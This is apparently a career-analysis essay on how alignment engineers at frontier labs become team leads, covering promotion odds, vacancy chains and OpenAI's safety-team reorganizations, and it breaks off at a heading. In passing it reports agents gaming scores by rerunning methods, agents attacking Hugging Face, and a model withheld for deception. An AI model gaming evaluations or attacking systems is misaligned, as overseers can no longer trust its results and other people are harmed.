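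Experience working with others was a better sign of who would manage well. Workers who had shared their sales with more colleagues tended to become better managers, but they weren't consistently more likely to be promoted.

Benson and colleagues expect the same tension in science and engineering, though they tested only sales. That tension probably applies well to people managers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that managing is a very different skill from research, and that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst because they are too busy or have no patience for developing people.

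It carries over less well to research leads, who still have to design experiments and judge results, while a sales manager spends much of the week on coaching and administration. An engineer who chose projects well has shown part of what the new job requires. The finding about collaboration may not transfer neatly either. More than 40% of the sales workers had sold alone for the past year, whereas alignment researchers mostly work in teams, so having collaborators wouldn't distinguish anyone. Labs also have no equivalent of dollar sales and have to go by things like papers and reputation, which could make their promotions better or worse than those of the sales firms. No comparable study of AI labs seems to exist.

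A lab can reduce the risk by letting candidates supervise people before it promotes them, and by asking those people how it went. An engineer who wants to become a lead should want this trial too. If it goes badly, they may still be able to become a research lead at a lab that separates that role from people management.

### What automated research changes

AI agents can now run experiments and propose methods, at least where there is a clear score to improve. The most relevant evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training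 method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed across three to five benchmarks.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

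Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic's shorter account of the study is easy to misread. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

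Human direction didn't help the agents, and this result matters more for careers. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either. On this kind of problem, an engineer who contributes only an idea for a method offers something the agents can already supply.

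People still chose the benchmarks, and they read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for each one before accepting it. The choice mattered because agents that optimized a single benchmark found methods that didn't generalize.

People also had to decide what counted as damage. Every winning method passed a check on the model's general abilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten cases is hard to attribute to chance. Someone applying Nanda's side-effects test would have asked for the methods to be examined more closely.

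#### Directing work sooner

The study itself, which came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, is the best example of people directing a lot of research early in their careers. Its agents produced 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and refine what the agents find.

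A new engineer can therefore practice planning work and checking results before they supervise anyone. They will also see agents cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. Learning to distrust suspiciously good results is useful preparation for leading research, but directing agents doesn't prepare an engineer well for managing people, because agents don't need coaching or a career plan.

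Agents might also help engineers develop research taste faster. An engineer can rank five methods in the morning and know by evening which one scored best. This feedback helps with choosing methods, but it doesn't show whether the problem was worth solving.

#### Losing the tasks that taught people

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The agents read papers, try a small improvement and check the score, which is very close to the exercise Nanda recommends for beginners. If a lab can buy that work for a few dollars an hour, it has less reason to pay a junior engineer to learn that way. That fits the fall in demand for junior people that MATS's interviewees expected.

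Engineers can also lose the practice even if they keep their jobs. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people who are learning to code should use a language model only as a tutor, because otherwise they won't understand what they have built. It is reasonable to worry that engineers who start out with agents develop judgment more slowly, but nobody appears to have measured this. Only one documented example supports the case for directing work sooner, and it comes from a company that sells the agents.

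#### Where human judgment still counts

Agents look much weaker when their work can't be scored quickly. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six frontier models propose experiments based on seven recent papers. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. But the study did not show that the agents were better at picking the most valuable experiment than a rule of always taking the first one on the list.

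*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work human researchers went on to do. The agents reached only 18% of the human level at matching those ideas. A proposal can match other researchers' work and still be wrong, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also rated them furthest behind on expected success. The agents mostly found the right topics but fell short on concrete approaches, which fits poorly with the idea that people will set the direction and leave the details to machines.

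The agents in Anthropic's study could test 150 approaches and keep the best, so they needed much less research taste. An engineer who wants to lead should look for projects where testing that many approaches isn't possible yet, because the problem has no good benchmark or each experiment takes weeks. If the benchmark is missing, building it would be a good first project to propose.

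## How growth and departures create lead posts

An engineer who is ready to lead a team may have to wait for a lead post to open. These posts open when a lab starts a new team, or when a current lead leaves or is promoted. Engineers have little influence over any of this, so two equally good engineers can have very different careers depending on which team they joined and when.

### How one exit opens several posts

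The sociologist Harrison White worked out how openings spread through an organization in *Chains of Opportunity* (1970). When somebody leaves a job, the person who takes it leaves another job empty, a third person moves into that one, and so on. White called this a vacancy chain. Degenne, Godart and Grossetti (2025), in *Harrison White, the Pioneer of Network Analysis*, connect the idea to his interest in the links between positions, which outlast the people who hold those positions.

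A chain ends when the organization hires an outsider or decides not to refill the last empty job. Suppose a lab has a head of safety, team leads below the head, and engineers below them, and that insiders get half the lead posts at each level. If the head leaves, there is a 50% chance that a team lead takes over, and then a 50% chance that an engineer takes over that lead's team. So the head's exit turns an engineer into a lead one time in four, while a team lead's exit does so one time in two. An engineer therefore has more reason to follow their own lead's plans than changes at the top, even though changes at the top get most of the press coverage.

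Chains of vacancies can also stall. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's interim head of safety systems, may have kept much of her old job. If so, her move left no vacancy below her, and there may be none until OpenAI appoints a permanent head.

When one company fills a post by hiring from another, the chain of vacancies can continue at the second company. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in early 2026 as its Head of Preparedness, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Nobody at OpenAI moved up into that job, but Anthropic lost someone who worked on safety, so it may have had a post to fill.

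Cohen's *The Ecological Dynamics of Careers* extends vacancy chains to whole industries. New companies create jobs, while closures and mergers destroy them, and these changes strongly affect careers at other companies. Data on job moves in one industry generally supported the theory. Anthropic's founding also fits it, since the company's founders had left jobs at OpenAI.

### The yearly chance of becoming a lead

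A short formula turns these openings into a rough probability. Take a group with L leads and s other staff for each lead, which makes sL people who might move up. In a year the lab creates gL new lead posts, and xL leads leave or move up. It also abolishes dL posts, including any empty ones it decides not to refill. That leaves (g + x − d)L posts to fill, and insiders get a share i of them. Dividing by the sL people who might move up gives the average chance that one of them becomes a lead that year:

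p = i(g + x − d) / s

If the number of staff per lead stays the same and the lab abolishes nothing, g is also the group's growth rate.

No lab publishes these inputs, so the values here are illustrative. Insiders get half the posts (i = 0.5), 15% of leads leave or move up each year (x = 0.15), the lab abolishes no posts (d = 0), and each lead has six staff (s = 6). A group of 24 staff then has four leads.

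With no growth, an average of 0.6 lead posts open each year. Insiders fill half of them, or about one every three years, so each of the 24 insiders has a 1.3% chance of promotion in a given year. If the group grows by 40% in a year, 2.2 posts open and the chance is 4.6%. If it doubles, 4.6 posts open and the chance is 9.6%.

Growth matters more than departures because labs can grow much faster than leads usually leave. If twice as many leads left a group that wasn't growing, the chance of promotion would rise to only 2.5%. In the model from *A Theory of Careers in Hierarchical Internal Labor Markets*, promotion rates also rise when a firm expands and fall when it contracts.

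So far, everyone on the team has counted as a candidate in the formula. Labs presumably prefer people who have been there for a while, so suppose only those with at least two years' tenure qualify. In a group that has doubled every year, three-quarters of the staff arrived within the past two years, so only 6 of the 24 qualify. With 2.3 posts going to insiders, each of the six has about a 38% chance of getting one.

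| Yearly growth | Chance for an average team member | Share with two years' tenure | Chance for those who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 100% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 4.6% | 51% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 9.6% | 25% | 38% |

The table assumes that none of the other staff leave. If 15% of them left each year, only 18% of the doubling group would qualify, and their chance would be 53%.

Nanda similarly told 80,000 Hours that people who join a fast-growing field or startup can quickly become some of its most experienced members, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are.

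An engineer who joins a doubling team today can't count on the 38% chance, because they need two years to qualify. If growth stops just as they qualify, their chance that year is 5%. Two years later, everyone hired during the boom also qualifies, and the chance falls to 1.3%. Joining a team early in its growth is therefore much better than joining late, but it is hard to tell from outside whether a team's growth is just starting or about to end.

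### How fast the teams have grown

Anthropic's interpretability team has the best public figures on team size. It had about four people when Nanda joined, 18 in June 2024, and by his guess at least 25 in mid-2025. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) gives the June 2024 figure and says the company was looking for at least five more senior engineers and two team managers.

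Going from 18 to 25 in a year is a 39% increase. If Nanda joined about four years before the interview, the average over the whole period was probably closer to 60% a year, so growth seems to have slowed.

With 39% growth and the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives each team member a 4.5% chance of becoming a lead in a given year. A team of 18 with three leads would have 1.6 openings a year, and insiders would fill fewer than one of them. On a team that small, one lead's decision to stay or leave could matter more than the growth rate.

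Figures for whole companies are easier to find but would give a much higher estimate. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 employees within a year, evidently 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic's growth between the end of 2024 and September 2026 works out at 2.7 times a year. Putting that rate into the formula gives a chance of about 15%, more than three times the estimate from the interpretability team's own growth. But company-wide growth includes salespeople, lawyers and product engineers, and hiring them doesn't create posts for alignment leads.

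By its own count, Google DeepMind's AGI safety staff grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in about the first eight months of 2024, nearly doubling in about 20 months. In August 2024 it had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is counted, since many others at the company work on the safety of current products.

Newer evidence about that team is more limited. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an undated entry in a directory of safety research, lists seven safety groups, including interpretability, amplified oversight (helping people supervise AI systems on tasks they would struggle to check alone) and an engineering group for automated alignment research. If each has one lead, there are about seven lead posts, though one is called a working group and may not be a team in the usual sense. Dividing the 2024 staff among the seven groups gives four to seven people per group, so six staff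 per lead is plausible.

In July 2026 Farquhar and Shah were hiring in all of the team's research areas, either to grow or to replace people who had left. Shah and Farquhar (2026) say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team now focuses more on getting its methods into production than it did in 2024. New lead posts may therefore be more like Arthur Conmy's job than Nanda's, which would suit research engineers.

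OpenAI grew while its long-term safety research shrank. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who left included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had co-led the superalignment team, and John Schulman, a co-founder. Kokotajlo had quit in April and was a critic of the company, so his count deserves some caution. OpenAI responded by defending its safety record in general terms.

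If leads left at the same rate as the 14 people out of 30 (47%) and the company replaced them all, the remaining staff would have a 3.9% chance under the formula, three times the figure for a stable team that isn't growing. If the company replaced nobody, d would equal x and the chance would be zero. OpenAI was closer to the second case, since it dissolved the superalignment team and some of the remaining researchers moved to other teams.

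### Inside and outside appointments

The share of posts that go to insiders is the hardest input to estimate, because labs announce important hires but often not promotions. The table lists prominent appointments since 2021 where the person's previous employer is reasonably clear. It includes heads of larger safety groups because appointments to lead a single team rarely make the news.

| Lead | Post | Came from | Inside or outside |
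|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI alignment team, 2021 | DeepMind | Outside |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI superalignment co-lead, 2023 | OpenAI | Inside |
| Jan Leike | New Anthropic alignment team, 2024 | OpenAI | Outside |
| Anca Dragan | Google DeepMind head of AI safety and alignment, by early 2024 | University of California, Berkeley | Outside |
| Dylan Scandinaro | OpenAI Head of Preparedness, 2026 | Anthropic | Outside |
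| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind interpretability team | Same team | Inside |
| Mia Glaese | OpenAI vice president of research and safety, 2026 | OpenAI | Inside |
| Saachi Jain | OpenAI interim head of safety systems, 2026 | OpenAI | Inside |
| Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI head of safety systems, 2024 | OpenAI | Probably inside |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic alignment science lead, by 2026 | Anthropic | Probably inside |
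| Arthur Conmy | Google DeepMind applied interpretability, by 2025 | Google DeepMind | Probably inside |
| Vikrant Varma | Google DeepMind research tools, by 2025 | Google DeepMind | Probably inside |

The last four seem to have worked at their company before they became leads, but there is little public detail about how they got the post. Insiders got four of the eight posts if we exclude these cases and eight of the twelve if we include them, so i is between 0.5 and 0.67. At 40% growth, the chance would be 4.6% at the low end of that range and 6.1% at the high end.

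Twelve appointments are far too few for a reliable estimate, and three of them were the same man's. Chris Olah isn't in the table because he co-founded Anthropic. I also left out Josh Batson, who leads the circuits effort within Anthropic's interpretability team, according to the introduction to his Stanford talk *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. He came to Anthropic from a biology institute, and it isn't clear whether he started as a lead.

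The true share promoted from within is probably higher for research leads on small teams, because their promotions often leave no public record, while outside appointments to senior posts are reported in the news. The share may well be lower for people managers, since Anthropic was advertising for two in 2024.

#### Why labs hire leads from outside

Fast growth gives labs a reason to hire leads from outside. In the doubling group of 24, nearly five lead posts open in a year, and only six people have been there for two years. Some of the six won't want to lead, and some would be bad at it. The lab then has to promote people it barely knows or hire leads who have done the job before. The 38% figure is probably too high, because i would fall when few staff are experienced.

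Labs also want management experience, which their engineers often lack. In *Team Manager, Interpretability*, an older listing than the one described in the first section, Anthropic asks for an experienced manager and treats even one year of technical work as a bonus.

Some posts also need someone with particular skills. *No Vacancies?* (2016), a theoretical paper on how organizations move people between jobs, argues that the match between person and post matters more when skills are specialized. It gives the example of a tax accountant who knows the oil industry but might do badly at preparing technology firms to go public. Similarly, an engineer who has spent three years on interpretability may be a poor choice to lead work on biological misuse.

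Sam Altman gave this kind of reason for hiring Scandinaro, whom he called "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder. He said OpenAI was working on extremely powerful models and that he planned to make changes across the company with Scandinaro. A chief executive can be expected to praise a new hire, but Altman's backing may make it easier for a newcomer to change how other teams work.

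People who expected a job may stop trying or leave if it goes to an outsider. *No Vacancies?* cites economic research arguing that firms sometimes pass over a better outside candidate for this reason. At a lab, a disappointed internal candidate can usually find a job at a competitor.

Outside appointments can help engineers at the lab the new lead came from. Leike came from another frontier lab both times he was an outside hire, and so did Scandinaro. Each move gave engineers at the other lab a better chance of getting a lead post, at least if the lab wanted to replace the person who left.

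### Where the formula goes wrong

The number of staff per lead depends on which leads one counts. Anthropic's older listing describes three interpretability subteams and appears to date from around the time the team had 18 members, which would mean about six people per subteam. But Anthropic was pairing a technical lead with a manager on larger teams, because it thought engineering, research, project management and people management were too much for one person. A subteam with both would have two lead posts for about six people, or one post for every three.

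On its own, that would double the chance at 40% growth from 4.6% to 9.2%. But the extra posts only help engineers who can get the manager jobs. If outsiders took all of those and insiders still got half the research lead jobs, the chance would fall back to 4.6%.

Growth in staff doesn't always bring new lead posts either. In April 2026 Anthropic was still recruiting engineers and scientists for interpretability but had no manager positions open there. If a team grows by 40% and the lab gives each lead more people, g is zero. The chance of becoming a lead is then no better than on a team that isn't growing, and it falls in later years as more people compete for the same posts.

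A deeper problem is that the formula assumes people move up only when a post is empty. *No Vacancies?* calls this a "job-pull" system and contrasts it with "person-push", in which an organization promotes people once they meet a standard. Investment banks, law firms and American universities mostly use person-push, as did the research department of a forestry company.

In a person-push system, people often take on the larger job before they are formally promoted to it, so growth matters less and individual performance matters more. The formula would then be too pessimistic for a strong engineer and too optimistic for a weak one.

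The paper predicts person-push where conditions change quickly and losing good people would hurt, and job-pull where skills are specialized. All three are true of frontier labs. The paper doesn't test any of these predictions, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

Labs may well use both systems, depending on the kind of promotion. A lab can make any number of engineers "senior" without an empty post, but it can't have six people setting the direction of a team of six. Similarly, from the 1940s to the 1980s, assistant professors at Harvard could get tenure only if they were good enough and their department had a free tenured position. Some who were good enough missed out because no position was free when they came up for tenure.

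Having no vacancy also makes it easier for managers to say no. Harvard could cite its rule without discussing the merits of the case, and a research manager can likewise tell an engineer that there's no lead post at the moment. That may be true, but organizations do create posts for people whom senior managers want to keep. An engineer who has proposed a promising project and is already supervising two people on it has a reasonable case for a small new team.

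Promotions of this kind can cause growth. *No Vacancies?* describes an argument that large American law firms grew because they kept promoting deserving lawyers to partner. Each new partner needed associates to be profitable, so the firms hired more associates, some of whom later became partners. A lab that promotes a good engineer to lead also has to find staff for that person. In the formula this counts as growth, although the promotion came first.

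Instead of relying on the illustrative numbers, someone comparing two offers could ask each team how many people it had a year ago and has now, how many leads it has, and whether the current lead expects to stay. The most useful question is probably where the last three leads came from. If they all came from outside, even very fast growth may not help an engineer much in moving up.

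## What reorganizations do to lead posts

A lab can also open or close lead posts without hiring or losing anybody, by changing which teams exist and whom they report to. OpenAI reorganized its safety teams in this way at least four times between October 2024 and August 2026. Most of the people affected seem to have stayed at the company, but several leads ended up without a team.

### Creating, splitting, merging and moving teams

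When a lab creates a team, it also creates a lead post, but it has often already chosen the lead. Sam Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead a new team called Mission Alignment, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Anthropic's new alignment team also started that year with Jan Leike in charge. An engineer can't compete for a post filled this way, but they can join in the first few months and be one of the most experienced members if the team ever needs a second lead.

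Splits are better for engineers because they create a new lead post. If a lab divides a team of 12 into two teams of six, the old lead would normally keep one, and the other needs a lead who already knows the work. The obvious candidate is whoever has been running its projects. Google DeepMind's two interpretability teams, led by Nanda and Conmy, may be an example, if Conmy's grew out of Nanda's.

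But a lab can also split a team among others that already have leads, which removes one lead post without creating another.

Merging two teams of six has a similar effect. One of the two leads loses the post, and everyone below them has one lead job to aim for instead of two. The displaced lead may leave, or may stay on as a research lead under the other, which can work well if the two have different strengths.

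When a team moves under a new executive, the number of posts stays the same at first. The lead keeps the job but has to defend the team's agenda to someone who didn't appoint them and may have other plans. Team members might notice little until the next hiring plan or round of appraisals.

### OpenAI's safety teams from 2024 to 2026

| Team | What OpenAI did | The lead | The members |
|---|---|---|---|
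| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Dissolved it | Miles Brundage resigned | One group moved to the chief economist; the rest went to other teams |
| Mission Alignment, by February 2026 | Disbanded it | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist, then left in July | Seven people moved to other teams |
| Safety Systems, July 2026 | Put it under the head of a merged safety and research organization | Johannes Heidecke left; Saachi Jain took over as interim head | New executive above them; changes lower down are unclear |
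| Preparedness, July–August 2026 | Disputed | Dylan Scandinaro moved to work on self-improving AI | Separate leaders for each type of risk, all under Jain |

AGI Readiness worked on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence. When Brundage resigned, he told colleagues that the economic research group, until recently part of his team, would move under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. The rest of his team would be spread across other teams, though Fortune (2024) noted that he didn't specify how.

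The economists probably had an easier time because they moved as a group and could presumably continue the same work, while each of the others had to find a place on a team with its own agenda. One person who had worked closely with Brundage on policy research left around the end of 2024. They said in a farewell message that, with Brundage and the team gone, they could do more for safe AI outside the company.

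Some of the projects survived, at least for a while. Brundage said he was working with Achiam to transfer them to Mission Alignment, which was then about a month old. OpenAI disbanded that team too, after 16 months, so any project that had moved there in 2024 and was still running in early 2026 needed a third team.

Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI called the team "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", according to Data Phoenix. OpenAI had some reason to make the team sound minor, having just disbanded it, but seven people with that job could hardly replace a large research program. The Next Web's description of the team as the successor to Superalignment, the research team OpenAI dissolved in May 2024, is therefore misleading for anyone interested in research careers. The end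 of Mission Alignment shows little about how secure technical lead posts are.

Achiam's new job was to study how the world will change in response to AI. Gizmodo reported that he resigned about five months later, in early July 2026, days before the news that Heidecke was leaving.

The July merger of safety and research under Mia Glaese affected far more technical staff. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Glaese had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, and that Jain had led safety teams. A Substack commentary, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, says Glaese reports to chief research officer Mark Chen. This is plausible, since Chen wrote the memo announcing her new role.

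Glaese gained from the merger, and Jain got a bigger job, though perhaps a temporary one. What happened to the leads below them is less clear, because Chen's memo, at least as the press reported it, covers only the top of the organization. If Glaese gave up running alignment day to day, someone else may have got that post, and others may have taken over the teams Jain used to lead.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization". Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July. By The Next Web's count, OpenAI had now put its safety organization under a research lead twice in less than two years, so some engineers may have been through the same change both times.

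### The argument over merging safety with research

Chen justified the merger in the memo by telling staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. In a statement to Wired, he said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

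Suppose a safety team first tests a model two weeks before its launch and finds that it often deceives users. The team can add a filter, ask for a delay or accept the problem. If the same people had been working with the training team months earlier, they might have traced the deception to a badly designed reward and fixed it easily. Chen's argument gets stronger as release cycles shrink, because there is less time for late fixes.

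The Next Web cites unnamed critics who object that a safety team inside research has less independence, and so less power to delay or block a product. If Jain, the head of safety systems, wants to hold a model back, she first has to convince Glaese, who is also responsible for research. If Glaese disagrees, the next person up is Chen, who runs research for the whole company. The research side can therefore settle the matter before the chief executive hears about it, whereas with separate reporting lines it would reach him as a disagreement between two senior people.

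Separate reporting lines don't guarantee much either. A chief executive who wants to launch can overrule an independent head of safety, and a team that works far from the models may not learn about a problem until it is too late to act.

Since the merger, OpenAI has held back at least one major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling its planned release on September 28, 2026. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* relays Jain's explanation that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites Astra as a model the company held back to meet its safety standards. It also says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

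OpenAI's decision to hold Astra back is decent evidence that a merged organization can stop a launch, but it is a poor test of the critics' objection. OpenAI still had a new model to sell, because it released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. It was also under heavy scrutiny after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Most importantly, the critics worry about cases where the research lead wants to release a model and the safety lead objects, and there is no sign that Glaese or Chen wanted to release Astra over Jain's objections.

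A safety lead would be in a stronger position if they could seek a review outside the research hierarchy. In its November post, OpenAI says its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The word "may" suggests that review is optional, so it matters who can request one. The critics' objection loses much of its force only if Jain or one of her team leads can do so without Glaese's or Chen's agreement.

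Chen is probably right that safety researchers should be involved earlier, but this doesn't require the person who can refuse a launch to report to the head of research. A lab could put safety engineers on its training teams and still have a separate executive for launch decisions. The merger may even help an engineer who wants to lead, since it brings safety teams closer to the training of new models, but it would make it harder for that engineer to stop a launch later.

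### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its first head was Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor on leave. In mid-2024 OpenAI reassigned him to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela then took over, and The Information reported that Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, began managing the team day to day.

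Patwardhan's case is the best example here of someone getting a management job early in their career because of a reorganization. A new head from elsewhere in the company needs someone who already knows how the team works, and that person may be quite junior.

Scandinaro became head of Preparedness in February 2026. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which is based on that report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI reportedly called the change streamlining. At the time, it was preparing to go public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

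"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) adds that Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness and that, as Engadget understood it, nothing else about the team had changed. Engadget apologized for its original story. The Next Web left its article up with the denial at the top and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

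In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks. The accounts differ on whether those people and their staff still make up one team.

Part of this may be a matter of wording. The three groups report to Jain, who also runs OpenAI's other safety teams, so they could be described as a Preparedness team that she leads or as three separate teams with the same boss. It would help to know whether the groups still plan their work together, whether they share a budget, and who below Jain combines their findings into one judgment about a model.

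The change of leadership is well supported, but the claim that OpenAI disbanded the team remains unproven. OpenAI knows its own structure better than any reporter, and its on-the-record denial is fairly specific. It also had a strong reason to deny the story, which came out weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The Financial Times presumably relied on people inside the company, whose reliability is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI's statement doesn't name a new head of Preparedness.

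Neither account makes clear whether the three research leaders already ran their areas under Scandinaro, so the effect on lead posts is uncertain. If they did, they kept their posts and now report directly to Jain, with one fewer layer of management above them. If OpenAI appointed them as part of the change, up to three people gained a lead post and one person lost a larger one. Either way, nobody now seems to run Preparedness as a whole, so engineers on the team have one fewer senior post to aim for.

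The Next Web also gives the case for dividing up the work. A central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and the people writing the assessments may not be the people closest to the models. But it warns that under the new structure, no single team sees all of a model's risks. The biology and cyber groups might each find a model only moderately worrying, while someone who looked at both sets of results would consider it very dangerous.

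### Where the displaced leads went

Three of these leads stayed at OpenAI after losing their teams, and the company gave each a new subject: reasoning for Madry, the long-term effects of AI on the world for Achiam, and the implications of self-improving AI for Scandinaro. None is reported to have taken over another safety team. People who prefer research to management might be happy with that, but it is a setback for anyone who wanted to run a team.

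Achiam stayed for about five months afterward. Madry stayed for nearly two years, left in May 2026, and later returned. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said in October he had asked Madry to return and work with him on the pace and implications of AI progress. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) quotes Madry as saying that his time away turned out to be more like a sabbatical. Losing a lead post doesn't have to end a career at the company. But Madry had a professorship to fall back on and a chief scientist who wanted him back, and few former research engineers will have either.

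Outsiders usually can't tell whether a lead lost a post because of a reorganization or whether the reorganization was a polite way to remove them. An unnamed source told Axios that the wider wave of executive departures was seen as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Those departures included business executives as well as safety staff, and there is no evidence that the description applies to anyone discussed here. Some employees instead saw the repeated changes as a sign of instability, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

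### Interim appointments

A month after OpenAI made Jain interim head of safety systems, its spokesperson called her "our head of safety". The spokesperson may have dropped "interim" because the appointment had become permanent, but without an announcement, the title could just as well be shorthand.

Jain hasn't acted like a caretaker, at least in public, where she was the one who explained why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But an interim head still creates problems for the leads underneath, who may have to argue for their agenda to two different bosses within a year. The interim head may also put off decisions that would constrain a successor, such as setting up a new team. An engineer hoping to lead that team could then have to wait another year.

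When a team lead leaves, the lab may ask a senior engineer to fill in as interim lead. This is a good way to get the management experience that job listings ask for, and the engineer can find out whether they like the work before committing to it. The risk is that the engineer does the job for months without a lead's authority, then hands it over to an outsider. Before accepting, the engineer should ask whether they will write appraisals and choose new hires, when the lab will decide on a permanent lead, and whether they can have their old projects back if it picks somebody else.

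### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's changes from a leaked memo, farewell messages and reporters' sources. If nobody talks about a reorganization at another lab, outsiders may never learn of it, so these cases don't show that OpenAI reorganizes its safety teams more than its competitors do.

Anthropic has grown so fast that it has probably redrawn its teams several times. At Google DeepMind, Shah's post seems to have been stable, but his team's shift toward production work could easily have created some lead posts below him and closed others. Candidates for either company may want to ask prospective colleagues how many managers they have had in the past two years.

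### What to do when your team is reorganized

Most of what an engineer needs to know won't be in the announcement. The steps below are in rough order of urgency.

1. Get the names of three people: the one who will write your next appraisal, the one who decides what the team works on, and the one who can approve new positions. After a merger these are often different people, and the new manager may not know who the other two are yet. Find out whom your manager reports to as well. If your old lead is leaving, ask them to write down an assessment of your work before they go, because the new manager will have seen none of it. This is especially important if you were about to be promoted.

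2. Ask who wants your project now. A project can lose its only supporter without anyone cancelling it, and it may then run out of computing time a few months later. Check that you still have the chips you were promised, that your collaborators can keep working with you from their new teams, and that you can still publish. If any of this is in doubt, give the new manager a page on what the project has found so far, what it still needs, and the earliest point at which it would produce something useful. A manager who has just inherited 15 projects is more likely to keep one that could finish in six weeks than one that needs another year.

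3. Find out how many people the team will have, and whether the positions it was hiring for still exist. If a team of eight had approval for four more people and loses it, a second lead is suddenly much less likely. Ask directly whether there will be a lead for your group or whether the new executive plans to run it personally. If the group is getting a lead and nobody has the job yet, say that you want it. Managers in the middle of a reorganization have a lot to sort out and may not think of you.

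4. If anyone above you is interim, ask when the company expects to decide, whether that person is a candidate, and what they can approve in the meantime. "We don't know yet" is a reasonable answer in the first month. After three months, it probably means that your promotion is waiting for someone who hasn't been hired. Ask then whether the next person up can approve it.

An engineer who still lacks a clear manager or a supported project after about three months should start talking to other teams, beginning with one that took in former colleagues. They can vouch for the engineer's work, and moving there is a smaller step than changing companies. An engineer who has both a manager and a project but sees no lead post ahead can wait longer, particularly if the team is growing.

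Asking people about this is safer than searching internal documents. Days after OpenAI cancelled the Astra release, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three researchers from its safety team. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information, according to Voice of Sikkim.

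## How long the rise to team lead takes

The six people in the table below each led a team within about four years of joining a frontier lab. Their timelines are a poor guide for a new engineer, because nobody publishes the dates of people who never led a team. Only one of the six definitely started as a research engineer.

The times here run from when a person joins the lab to when they first lead a team there, as research lead or people manager. Holding an interim post or running a team without the title counts as leading, but supervising a fellow doesn't. The table leaves out people hired straight into a lead post, such as Dylan Scandinaro at OpenAI.

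Earlier research experience needs a separate column because it can make a rise look much faster than it was. Someone who joins a lab after two years of research elsewhere has a head start over an engineer who has done none.

### Johannes Heidecke: analyst to head of safety

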